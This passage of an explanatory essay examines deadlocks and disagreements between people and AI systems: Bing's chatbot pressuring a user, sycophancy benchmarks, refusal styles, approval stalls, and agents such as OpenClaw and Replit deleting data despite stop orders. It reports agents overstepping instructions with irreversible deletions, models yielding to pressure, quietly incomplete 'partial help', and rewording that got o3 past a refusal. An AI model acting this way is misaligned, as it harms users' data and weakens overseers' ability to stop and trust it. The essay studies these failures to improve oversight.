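The chatbot finally offered the user three options: admit the mistake and apologize, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Each required the user to yield or leave. A better design would have taken the date from the computer's clock and treated it as settled, much as a case number should come from a ticket system rather than a language model.

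In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation so that the model "won't get confused". Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

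Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat turns took effect on a Friday. By the following Tuesday, the company had raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that many users had asked for longer chats.

Like a fixed limit on a support bot, the cap works without detecting the dispute, and clearing the conversation removes the wrong replies that kept the loop going. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions another incident from the same month, in which a journalist spent two hours trying to steer the chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love. The cap would have shortened that exchange too.

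But the cap ends productive conversations as well as quarrels. Someone who has spent five turns explaining a complicated travel plan has to explain it again. The user's corrections disappear along with the chatbot's mistakes, so the same dispute can start again in the next session. And within the five turns, the cap doesn't make the chatbot any more likely to accept what the phone shows.

### Models that give in

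A chatbot that dropped its answer whenever a user objected would have got the year right in this case, but only because the user was right. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence or its own better answer, is the opposite failure, in which the model ends the dispute by yielding. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that traced sycophancy partly to training. That research found that the people who rate a model's answers, and the software trained on their ratings, tend to rate agreeable answers above correct ones.

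Tests began to put more pressure on models in 2025. SycEval used four levels of objection, from simple disagreement to a made-up citation, and SYCON-Bench ran five-turn conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to as many as 25 turns. A language model played a user who was sure of something false, and it had to answer each of the tested model's replies with a new argument. The test used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

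A separate judging model scored each reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (collapse). A reply counted as a collapse only if the tested model stated the false claim as a general truth in its own words. The table shows the cumulative percentage of conversations that had collapsed.

| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 10 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
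|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact columns include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first answer was already wrong. Even so, a test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed 43% to 62% of each model's eventual collapses on false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse them, but don't give them comparable training in holding on to facts.

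In one conversation, the simulated user maintained that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still held this position firmly at turn 9, but it gave in at turn 12. The reasoning it wrote out before that reply described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none.

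This was fairly typical. In the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses, depending on the model and topic. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its reply, but these models probably still had the facts, so more information would not have helped them.

The score dropped most often after emotional appeals (44.3%), compared with 21.6% of plain objections and 20.0% of appeals to faulty logic. An assistant that is supposed to be kind to an upset user may have no way to do so except by agreeing. *FIGS* (2026) therefore argues for separating acknowledgment of a person's concern from endorsement of an unsupported claim. For example, an assistant can acknowledge that someone is frustrated and still say that the sensors detect metal.

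The percentages probably overstate how often real conversations end this way. The simulated user was not allowed to concede, even when a reply was persuasive, and it never left, so a conversation could end only with a collapse or at turn 25. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the simulated user and the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human reviewer agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

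The order of the models may not carry over to other tests either. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.01) between rankings of models under different types of pressure. The finding that longer arguments cause more collapses is more reliable, because it held for every model in the test.

### Why evidence should count and repetition should not

An assistant could be right to take a user's first objection seriously but wrong to give the same weight to each repetition. Suppose its answer has a 90% chance of being correct, or odds of 9 to 1, and users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones. The first objection halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A second objection in the same words should change almost nothing, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether the answer is right or wrong.

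If the assistant counted every objection as separate evidence, the odds after *n* objections would be

9 / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that the answer is correct would fall to 69% after the second objection, 53% after the third and 36% after the fourth. The assistant would then drop a good answer, although it had learned nothing since the first objection. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that language models make roughly this mistake and treat repeated assertions as independent. That would explain why they yield to repetition, but it fits the traffic light conversation less well, because the model's reasoning there still contained the right answer.

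The user's phone in the Bing dispute was new evidence, and a good assistant would have changed its answer as soon as the user mentioned it. It is difficult to train a model to respond to evidence like this while ignoring bare insistence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in four small open models. If a model's first answer was correct, the simulated user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one.

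Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the note. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. All four models made fewer corrections when the user presented the same note as their own opinion. This is unfortunate for users, who often have the evidence but can seldom present it as an official reference.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to withstand pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the model's corrections by about 50 points, so the training had mostly made the model less likely to change its answers. Training on both abilities together worked better, but still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. They found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors,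 which may be why changing only one is hard. The behaviors may be easier to separate in larger models, which the experiment did not include.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, offer a way to measure whether a model makes the distinction. They put the same question to a model under four conditions, with and without relevant evidence and with and without pressure from somebody who wants a particular answer. Suppose the question is whether a patient should get antibiotics, and the model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

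| | No pressure | Pressure to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant evidence | 40% | 55% |
| Evidence of a bacterial infection | 70% | 80% |

The effect of evidence is the average of the two vertical differences, (30 + 25) / 2 = 27.5 points. The effect of pressure is the average of the two horizontal differences, (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5 points. A good assistant would show a large effect of evidence and almost no effect of pressure.

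In some of Guo and Cui's tests, instructions to resist pressure made the pressure effect negative, so that the model moved away from whatever the person wanted. The person's wishes still determine such a model's answer, so it is no more independent than a sycophantic one. Asking for explicit reasoning may be safer. In *SWAY* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model that reasoned step by step moved towards a claim when given supporting evidence and away from it when given opposing evidence.

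An assistant that has restated its answer once could also respond to the second objection by saying what evidence would change its answer and asking whether the user has it. The Bing user could have answered that question immediately. The person with the theory about weight sensors would have had to look for a source, and perhaps would have found the right explanation while looking.

### Tools, teammates and personal quarrels

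People can respond differently to the same disagreement with an AI system depending on what they think it is. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mental models of such systems. People who see the system as an advanced tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter. They ask what data and method it used, and their trust depends on how well it performs. People who see it as a humanlike teammate explain the disagreement in terms of motives and roles. Their trust also depends on whether the system seems sincere and well-meaning, so they may take a contrary answer as a sign of disloyalty or an attempt to take charge.

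Bing's chatbot encouraged the second view. It told the user, "You have not been a good user", and complained that the user was wasting its time. A remark about someone's character gives that person something new to dispute, and checking the date can't resolve that dispute.

Matthews and colleagues found a possible example in their own research. Participants in an immersive simulation judged whether people in urban scenes were a threat, and a robot partner disagreed with them most of the time. Some participants could ask the robot to justify its judgment, and some of these also heard it reason aloud. The researchers expected this to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but it reduced both, compared with a single message about how the robot worked or a statement that it meant well.

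The researchers' explanation is that conversation made the robot seem like a person, and therefore like an obstructive colleague, whereas participants could forgive a tool for being wrong in a difficult situation. This is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and they describe their whole theory as preliminary. Participants who asked for justifications also spent longer on the disagreement, and some may have found the scripted reasons weak. In more cooperative settings, reasoning aloud has improved people's view of a robot.

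A chat assistant that is right has a particular problem, because it can offer only conversation. Matthews and colleagues cite a study of more than 200,000 dialogues in which people gradually came to address language models more like people. Developers can't prevent this entirely, but an assistant can avoid complaining about the user's attitude or claiming hurt feelings. It can also keep returning to the method behind its answer.

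### Locating a disagreement by its weights

For technical disagreements, Matthews and colleagues recommend the Brunswik Lens Model, which describes judgments based on several imperfect cues. Each cue has two weights, one for how much a person relies on it and one for how well it predicts the outcome. Comparing how much two people rely on each cue can show where they disagree.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether an email is phishing, a fraudulent attempt to obtain passwords or money. The user and the assistant each consider the three cues in the table and add up the weights of those present. A total above 50 means "probably phishing". The email's sender address doesn't match the company and there is no signature block, but the grammar is perfect. All the weights are invented.

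| Cue | Present? | User's weight | Assistant's weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender address doesn't match | Yes | 25 | 60 | 50 |
| Grammatical errors | No | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| No signature block | Yes | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Total for this email | | 45 | 75 | 70 |

The user concludes that the email is probably genuine, and the assistant concludes the opposite. They could repeat these conclusions all afternoon. If *u* and *a* are the user's and the assistant's weights for a cue, and *x* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, the gap between their totals is the sum over all cues of

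(*a* − *u*)*x*

The difference is 60 − 25 = 35 for the sender address and 15 − 20 = −5 for the missing signature. Grammar contributes nothing because this email has no errors. The 30-point gap therefore comes from the sender address, and the useful question is how often a mismatched address has meant fraud in the past. The two also differ by 30 points on grammar, but arguing about that would not help them decide about this email.

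Matthews and colleagues mention averaging the weights as one form of compromise. Here, averaging would give a total of 60, which is closer to the true 70 than the user's total but further from it than the assistant's. Averaging helps when two judges err in opposite directions, but when one is nearly right, it amounts to yielding to the other out of politeness, and past emails are a better guide.

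The comparison assumes that the user and the assistant are using the same cues. If the user misread the address and thought it matched, the user's total would be 20, and discussing the weights would not reveal the mistake. An assistant's account of its own weights may also be inaccurate. A more reliable method is to give the assistant several versions of the email, changing one cue at a time, and see how its judgment changes.

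Some disputes don't break down into cues. For example, two people may explain a friend's silence with incompatible stories, which can't be averaged into a coherent one. Matthews and colleagues think that one side then has to recognize that the other account has better support. A user often has most of the relevant facts, so a chat assistant may do better to offer its account as one possibility and stop there.

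### Four ways to decline

An assistant that declines a request is deciding what to provide, so winning an argument about the facts may not help the user. A flat refusal works like a hard stop in hospital software, but the user has no equivalent of the pharmacist who can lift it and can only rephrase the request.

Rewording a refused request sometimes works, which gives people a reason to keep trying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused a blunter version in a single sentence. The wording made the difference because OpenAI had trained o3 to judge whether a request seemed harmful.

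Intent is hard to judge from a request. Someone who asks for classic jokes may be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, used pairs of harmless and harmful motives like these to study how people react to different answers. They asked 480 people in the United States to each imagine making eight requests, half with a harmless motive and half with a harmful one. The participants read prepared responses in five styles, from a flat refusal to a complete answer, and rated each response immediately, producing 3,840 ratings.

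People liked complete answers best. The table compares the other four styles. Its last column is an inference, because the experiment had only one exchange per request, so no requests were repeated.

| Response | What the user receives | How people rated it | Why the user might ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | A short "no" | Worst, especially for helpfulness and willingness to use the assistant again | Does not know what was wrong with the request |
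| Refusal with reasons | A "no" and an explanation | Better, particularly for transparency | Disputes the reason |
| Safer alternative | A "no" and an offer of related information | Better than a flat refusal, slightly worse than reasons | The alternative does not serve the purpose |
| Partial help | General information, without a "no" | Best of the four, with less than half the loss in positive ratings of a flat refusal | Thinks the assistant misunderstood |

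The person's motive hardly affected the ratings overall. The biggest factor was whether the response matched what the person had expected. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate more on how an assistant declines and less on detecting intent, although they found that detection still helps by directing refusals to the right people.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely gave partial help without being asked. The reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked such answers last. They see this as a mismatch between training and what users want.

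But users' ratings are a doubtful standard for refusals. Participants with a harmful motive were also happiest with a complete answer, so a developer who followed only the ratings would refuse nothing. The popularity of partial help may also depend on slight deception. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete response that appears cooperative, without disclosing that anything has been withheld, and they acknowledge that it creates an "illusion of compliance".

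Withholding an answer without saying so can do harm. Suppose a caregiver asks how far apart to space two medicines, and the assistant replies with general remarks about reading labels. If the caregiver doesn't realize that the assistant is withholding the answer, they will naturally ask again, more precisely each time, and the exchange starts to resemble the one between the double-charged shoe customer and the support bot. Worse, the caregiver may take the vague reply for the whole answer and not call a pharmacist. A flat refusal is more annoying, but people who get one know to look elsewhere.

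Giving a reason has a drawback too, because users can argue with it. If the assistant says it can't discuss a drug because the question might concern self-harm, the user can answer that it doesn't, and the assistant has no way to check. The explanations in the experiment with the robot and the comfort zone did not restore people's trust either. A reason is most useful when it tells users what they could do differently.

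### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI tried to remove the advantage of rewording with a method it calls safe completions, which it used to train GPT-5. Training first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. In a second stage, the model tries out responses and receives a reward for each, equal to

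*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the response is and *s* is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Multiplying the scores means that neither can make up for the absence of the other. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that directs the user to a legitimate source might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to look for something useful that it can safely say.

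GPT-5's response to the pyrotechnics request shows the result. It stated which details it would not give and recommended the relevant safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and a licensed professional. Unlike the partial help in the study by Zheng and colleagues, this response tells users what is missing and where they could get it if they have a legitimate purpose.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. In the first, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. In the second, they compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations, and a reasoning model graded the responses. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 on malicious ones.

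Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained on refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The first pair is the better evidence for the method, because the method was meant to be the only difference between the two models. It shows a large gain in helpfulness and about the same safety. The smaller model became slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and reviewers judged single responses, so it doesn't show whether users stop asking sooner.

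Repeated requests could also weaken the method. Each response may be harmless by itself, but ten increasingly specific ones can add up to the instructions the assistant declined to give. Small trim movements added up in the same way on the original 737 MAX. To prevent this, the safety score has to cover everything the assistant has already provided in the conversation, though a user could still get around it by starting a new chat.

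Even people with a good reason to ask, such as a licensed pyrotechnician, get a pointer to a data sheet instead of an answer. The loss is small if the data sheet is easy to find, but greater for a nurse on a night shift with nobody to call.

### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that a model should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under such a scheme, repeating a request gives it no more authority. OpenAI justifies the chain partly by its respect for human autonomy, because a model that chose which instructions to follow based on its own idea of the public good would put the company in charge of moral questions.

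The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also tells the assistant not to change its position solely to agree with a user, although it may acknowledge why the user disagrees. If the assistant won't do all of a task, it should say where its response falls short. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

In the constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It recommends looking for alternatives to outright refusal, such as helping with part of the task or suggesting a safer way to reach the goal. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it should say openly that it is declining, and it should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort.

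Both companies therefore reject partial help that doesn't disclose what it leaves out, although people in the 2025 study preferred it to any other kind of refusal. A designer can keep most of the substance by having the assistant give the general information and add a sentence about what is missing. None of these studies measured how popular the response would remain with that sentence added. Research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a similar approach, keeping the refusal while steering the rest of the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

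The companies behind GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 have written rules telling their models not to give in to pressure, but the models still gave up on 65% and 74% of the false-fact questions, respectively, within 25 turns. Partial yielding is even harder to catch. In one of the stereotype conversations from the same study, a model declined to say that the people of a certain country were thieves, then advised the traveler to act as if they were. The judge did not count this as a collapse, but the advice was arguably worse than the statement would have been.

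### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. It intended this for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, such as repeated demands for sexual content involving children. Claude was supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or if the user asked it to. After Claude ended a conversation, the user could not send more messages in it but could immediately start another one, or go back and edit an earlier message.

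Anthropic presented the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have interests that abuse might harm, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. The feature can break a deadlock either way, because it stops the exchange.

This feature is more selective than Bing's five-turn cap, since ordinary users would almost never encounter it. But the model decides which conversations qualify, and it is one of the two parties to the dispute. If it mistook an angry correction for abuse, it could end the conversation just when the user was right. Bing's chatbot, which told its user to come back with a better attitude, suggests how this could go wrong. Limiting the feature to abuse and extreme requests reduces the risk, and so does letting users edit an earlier message, which saves them from losing a long piece of work.

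The more serious objection to ending a chat is that the user may need help. Someone in a crisis can be abusive, repeat the same message for an hour, or ask for dangerous information to use on themselves. Closing the chat might confirm a feeling that nobody will listen. Anthropic therefore told Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

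That exception depends on the model recognizing the risk, which people don't always state. If a model misses it and ends the chat, the user gets an empty box instead of a reply. Keeping the conversation open is also risky because a model that gives way to emotional appeals may eventually agree to something harmful. When someone might be in danger, the assistant can keep declining the request while continuing to talk and giving them the number of a crisis line. If it does end a chat, the closing screen can show that number to everyone, including people whose distress the model missed.

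## Software agents that wait for approval or ignore a stop command

A user stuck in an exchange with a chat assistant can close the window, because the assistant produces only text. A software agent can also edit files, run commands and send email from a person's accounts, often while the person is doing something else. It may stop and wait for permission that nobody gives, or carry on after the person has told it to stop.

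### How an agent asks permission

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model can act on files only through the program. It writes a request, such as a command to delete a folder, and the program runs the command, refuses it or asks the user whether to run it. The program then adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

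Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval in manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file. The task does not continue until the person answers.

### A spreadsheet that nobody can open

Suppose an agent is updating a department's budget. It locks the spreadsheet so that nobody can change the figures halfway through, then asks the manager to approve moving $8,000 from travel to equipment. The manager wants to see the travel balance first but can't open the file, because the agent keeps it locked until the manager answers.

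The agent and the manager are each waiting for the other, which meets all four of the 1971 conditions for deadlock. The manager may not realize this, because the approval request arrives in a chat app while the spreadsheet program shows only that the file is in use.

*The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars*, a blog post for developers, describes a longer chain in which two agents each need information from the other, and each request needs approval from a different person. One approver is at lunch and the other is on a call, neither knows about the other, and the work stops for 19 hours. The story seems to be an illustration rather than a documented incident, but the post identifies a real design choice behind it. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the state of a paused agent with no built-in time limit.

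Users of Cursor, a code editor with an agent, have reported a simpler kind of stall, in which the agent waits for approval but gives the user no way to respond. In *Bug Report*, posted on the company's forum, a user describes an agent that was waiting for permission to run a command although no approval dialog had appeared. The agent resumed when the user sent another message. In its reply, Cursor acknowledged a problem with the approval process. In *Cannot see or approve agent requested commands requiring approval*, the company called missing approval buttons a known issue and advised users to stop the agent and start a new chat.

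### Four remedies and their risks

| Remedy | What changes in the budget example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | After an hour the request expires and the agent unlocks the file | The manager was in a meeting, and the agent has to start again |
| Release of the file | The agent saves a draft and unlocks the spreadsheet before it asks | Somebody spends the travel money in the meantime, and the manager approves a transfer the budget can't cover |
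| Safe default | If nobody answers, the money stays where it is | The department misses the deadline for buying the equipment |
| Visible queue | The manager sees the request, how long it has waited and which file it is holding up | The list grows until people stop reading it |

Unlocking the spreadsheet is the best first step because it removes the cause of the deadlock. Before the agent moves the money, it should then check that the balance hasn't changed since the manager saw it. Cloudflare, which sells tools for running agents, offers an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. That frees the computer, but the spreadsheet stays locked unless the developer also has the agent unlock it.

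A time limit catches deadlocks that the designer did not foresee, but it can be too short for a long task. If a manager answers 80% of requests within the hour and a task needs five approvals, the chance of getting all five in time is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The agent therefore needs to save its work at each step, so that it loses only one step if an answer is late.

The designer also has to decide how the software should handle a request for approval that nobody answers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts, treats the request as denied if no decision arrives in time, and tells the agent so. By default, it also refuses if it can't reach an approval screen. Refusing is sensible for a command that deletes files, but less so for a request for a necessary drug, as the delays in the Philadelphia trial showed.

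A queue of pending approvals helps people find a deadlock but doesn't end it by itself. Cloudflare's documentation describes combining such a queue with a time limit, so that a request everyone overlooks still expires.

### The inbox that OpenClaw emptied

In February 2026, Summer Yue had the opposite problem with OpenClaw, an agent that did not wait for her approval. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before asking it to look at her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

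Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. OpenClaw was searching the inbox and deleting old messages, and its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued.

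Meta's AI alignment director ended the OpenClaw agent's processes on her Mac mini, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that the agent had by then irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue said the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her instruction to wait was in that part, and the summary left it out. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be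 proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but probably not why they continued. The three stop messages were new, so the program is unlikely to have summarized them away. They may not have reached the model in time, or the model may have received them and continued deleting.

The agent overrode Yue, and its deletions took effect no matter what she typed on her phone. The exchange was not quite a deadlock, because the agent kept making progress.

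### Why a stop message is not a stop control

A message such as "stop" normally becomes part of the model's input, like any other text. The model receives the message only when the program next calls it, and even then may give more weight to other input. A stop control works through the surrounding program, which cancels the run without calling the model.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how the program handles ordinary messages and stop commands differently. By default, it delivers new messages between commands and doesn't interrupt one that is already running. In other modes, it holds them until the whole run ends. The documentation warns that an ordinary request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped." Real stop commands take a separate path, and the program reports whether the cancellation worked.

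Suppose a model has asked for ten commands that each delete 20 emails, and the user writes "stop" during the third.

| What happens to the user's message | Emails deleted |
|---|---|
| The program treats it as a stop command and cancels the third command | 40 to 60 |
| The program delivers it after the third command and skips the other seven | 60, unless the model then decides to continue |
| All ten commands are already running side by side, and the program delivers it afterwards | 200 |
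| The program holds it until the run ends | At least 200 |

Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue OpenClaw already recognized a plain "stop" as a command. If so, that one word might have worked where her more emphatic messages failed. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a test version dated February 24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognized phrases. The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her stop messages.

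The phrase still has to be the entire message. This prevents a remark like "stop using blue in the charts" from ending the run, but "stop, that's my real inbox" may not work either. A button avoids the problem because the program doesn't have to interpret wording.

Even proper stop controls have limits. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user ends a background process by asking the agent to do it, which sends the request back through the model. In Cursor, the Stop button cancels the current command, but the agent treats this as a rejection rather than a pause, according to a company reply in *Cursor often stuck after git-commit*. The agent may then try a different command when the user only wanted time to think.

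Some actions are also too fast to stop. Wang and colleagues describe a Cursor agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read the command and pressed a stop button in that time, so a safeguard has to work before the action starts or make it reversible.

### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues studied such failures in two public collections of AI incidents, as they stood on June 17, 2026. From 3,754 records they selected 950 candidates, then excluded those that did not involve a real agent, an actual failure, or an interaction with people. They sorted the remaining 695 into 12 types of failure. One incident could belong to several types, so the counts below can't be added up.

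| Type of failure | Incidents | User involved at each step | Agent working largely on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
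| No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The third row includes Yue's case and that of an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. It also includes the Bing chatbot's quarrels with users, so the category isn't limited to agents that act in people's accounts.

The researchers warn that these counts cover only reported failures and do not show how common each type is. Severe cases, consumer products and English-language news are probably overrepresented. Approval deadlocks are probably almost absent, since news outlets are unlikely to report that a budget sat untouched for an afternoon. The sharp contrast in the second row is consistent with the idea that agents leave people less time to react, but the researchers draw no conclusion about frequency from it.

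Their main practical finding is that users could delegate a task or switch the agent off, but had few controls in between. When Figma's design tool repeatedly produced copies of Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. When an Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty apartment in Germany, its owner could not stop it by phone, and police went in and unplugged it.

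Incident collections can exaggerate this gap because they rarely include cases where a user paused an agent in time and corrected it, which leaves no harm to report. But the reported incidents do show that an instruction in the chat can fail when it is the only limit. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database although the founder had told it to make no changes. The researchers describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others, not as a boundary.

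### Controls between delegation and shutdown

Pausing an agent keeps the task and its results but prevents the next action. If Yue had been able to pause hers, she could have asked what it was doing without losing more email while she waited. Replit now has a Stop control and a separate, visible queue of the user's messages, so users can at least see when the agent hasn't acted on a correction yet. They can also edit or reorder waiting messages, or move one into the current turn.

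Narrowing an agent's task works best when the surrounding program enforces the limit. If Yue's agent had been able to read the inbox but not delete anything, it would still have tried to delete emails after losing her instruction, but none would have gone missing.

An action can be undone only if the data it removes or changes can still be recovered. Google's Antigravity agent once deleted a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. An undo button added to the interface afterwards could not have helped. A developer can instead give an email agent only a command that moves messages to the trash, where they stay for a month.

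Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a prototype called TaskVM that combines several of these controls. The user doesn't approve a list of steps but states which facts should change and which must stay the same. To postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the agent has to change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. The task counts as complete only if both parts hold:

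observed state satisfies the desired changes **and** observed state satisfies the protected facts

In TaskVM, a separate model uses fresh screenshots to check whether an action succeeded, because the agent's own report may be wrong. The user can pause, resume or roll back the task. TaskVM also marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Moving a calendar entry is reversible, while a mistaken announcement is compensatable because it can only be followed by a correction. The screenshot check comes after the action, so it would detect that an email had been permanently deleted but could not restore it.

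In the main user study, 37 people tried both TaskVM and a conversational interface. They felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. The researchers replayed the same agent actions in both versions, so the difference came from the interface, not the agent. Because the actions were replayed, the ratings don't show that people would have prevented more damage with TaskVM. In a follow-up, 14 of the participants watched a live model carry out tasks they had written themselves. They used the recovery controls and asked for more of them. In a separate automated test with 36 tasks, TaskVM kept to the user's conditions more often but needed more computation.

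Few studies so far have tested one control against another. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports interviews with eight designers and observations of 20 users with a mock agent that a researcher operated by hand, but its aim was to list design considerations, not to compare controls. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes controls that stay available throughout a task, so people who are busy elsewhere can check or adjust the task whenever they want, not only when the agent asks.

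People seem to move in this direction on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same Anthropic study, new users fully automate approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Working this way relies on the stop control, since the person no longer checks each action beforehand.

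### When people approve without reading

People can get used to clicking "yes", so more approval requests are not always safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. Similarly, a high override rate for drug alerts can mean that the alerts are bad.

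An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

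The classifier missed only six commands that a tester caught, so the human check added almost nothing. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, just under 90%. But the testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, and they might have read more carefully on their own computers. Anthropic also benefits if people let its agent run for longer.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. The Dutch office workers who permanently disabled their automatic blinds reacted in a similar way.

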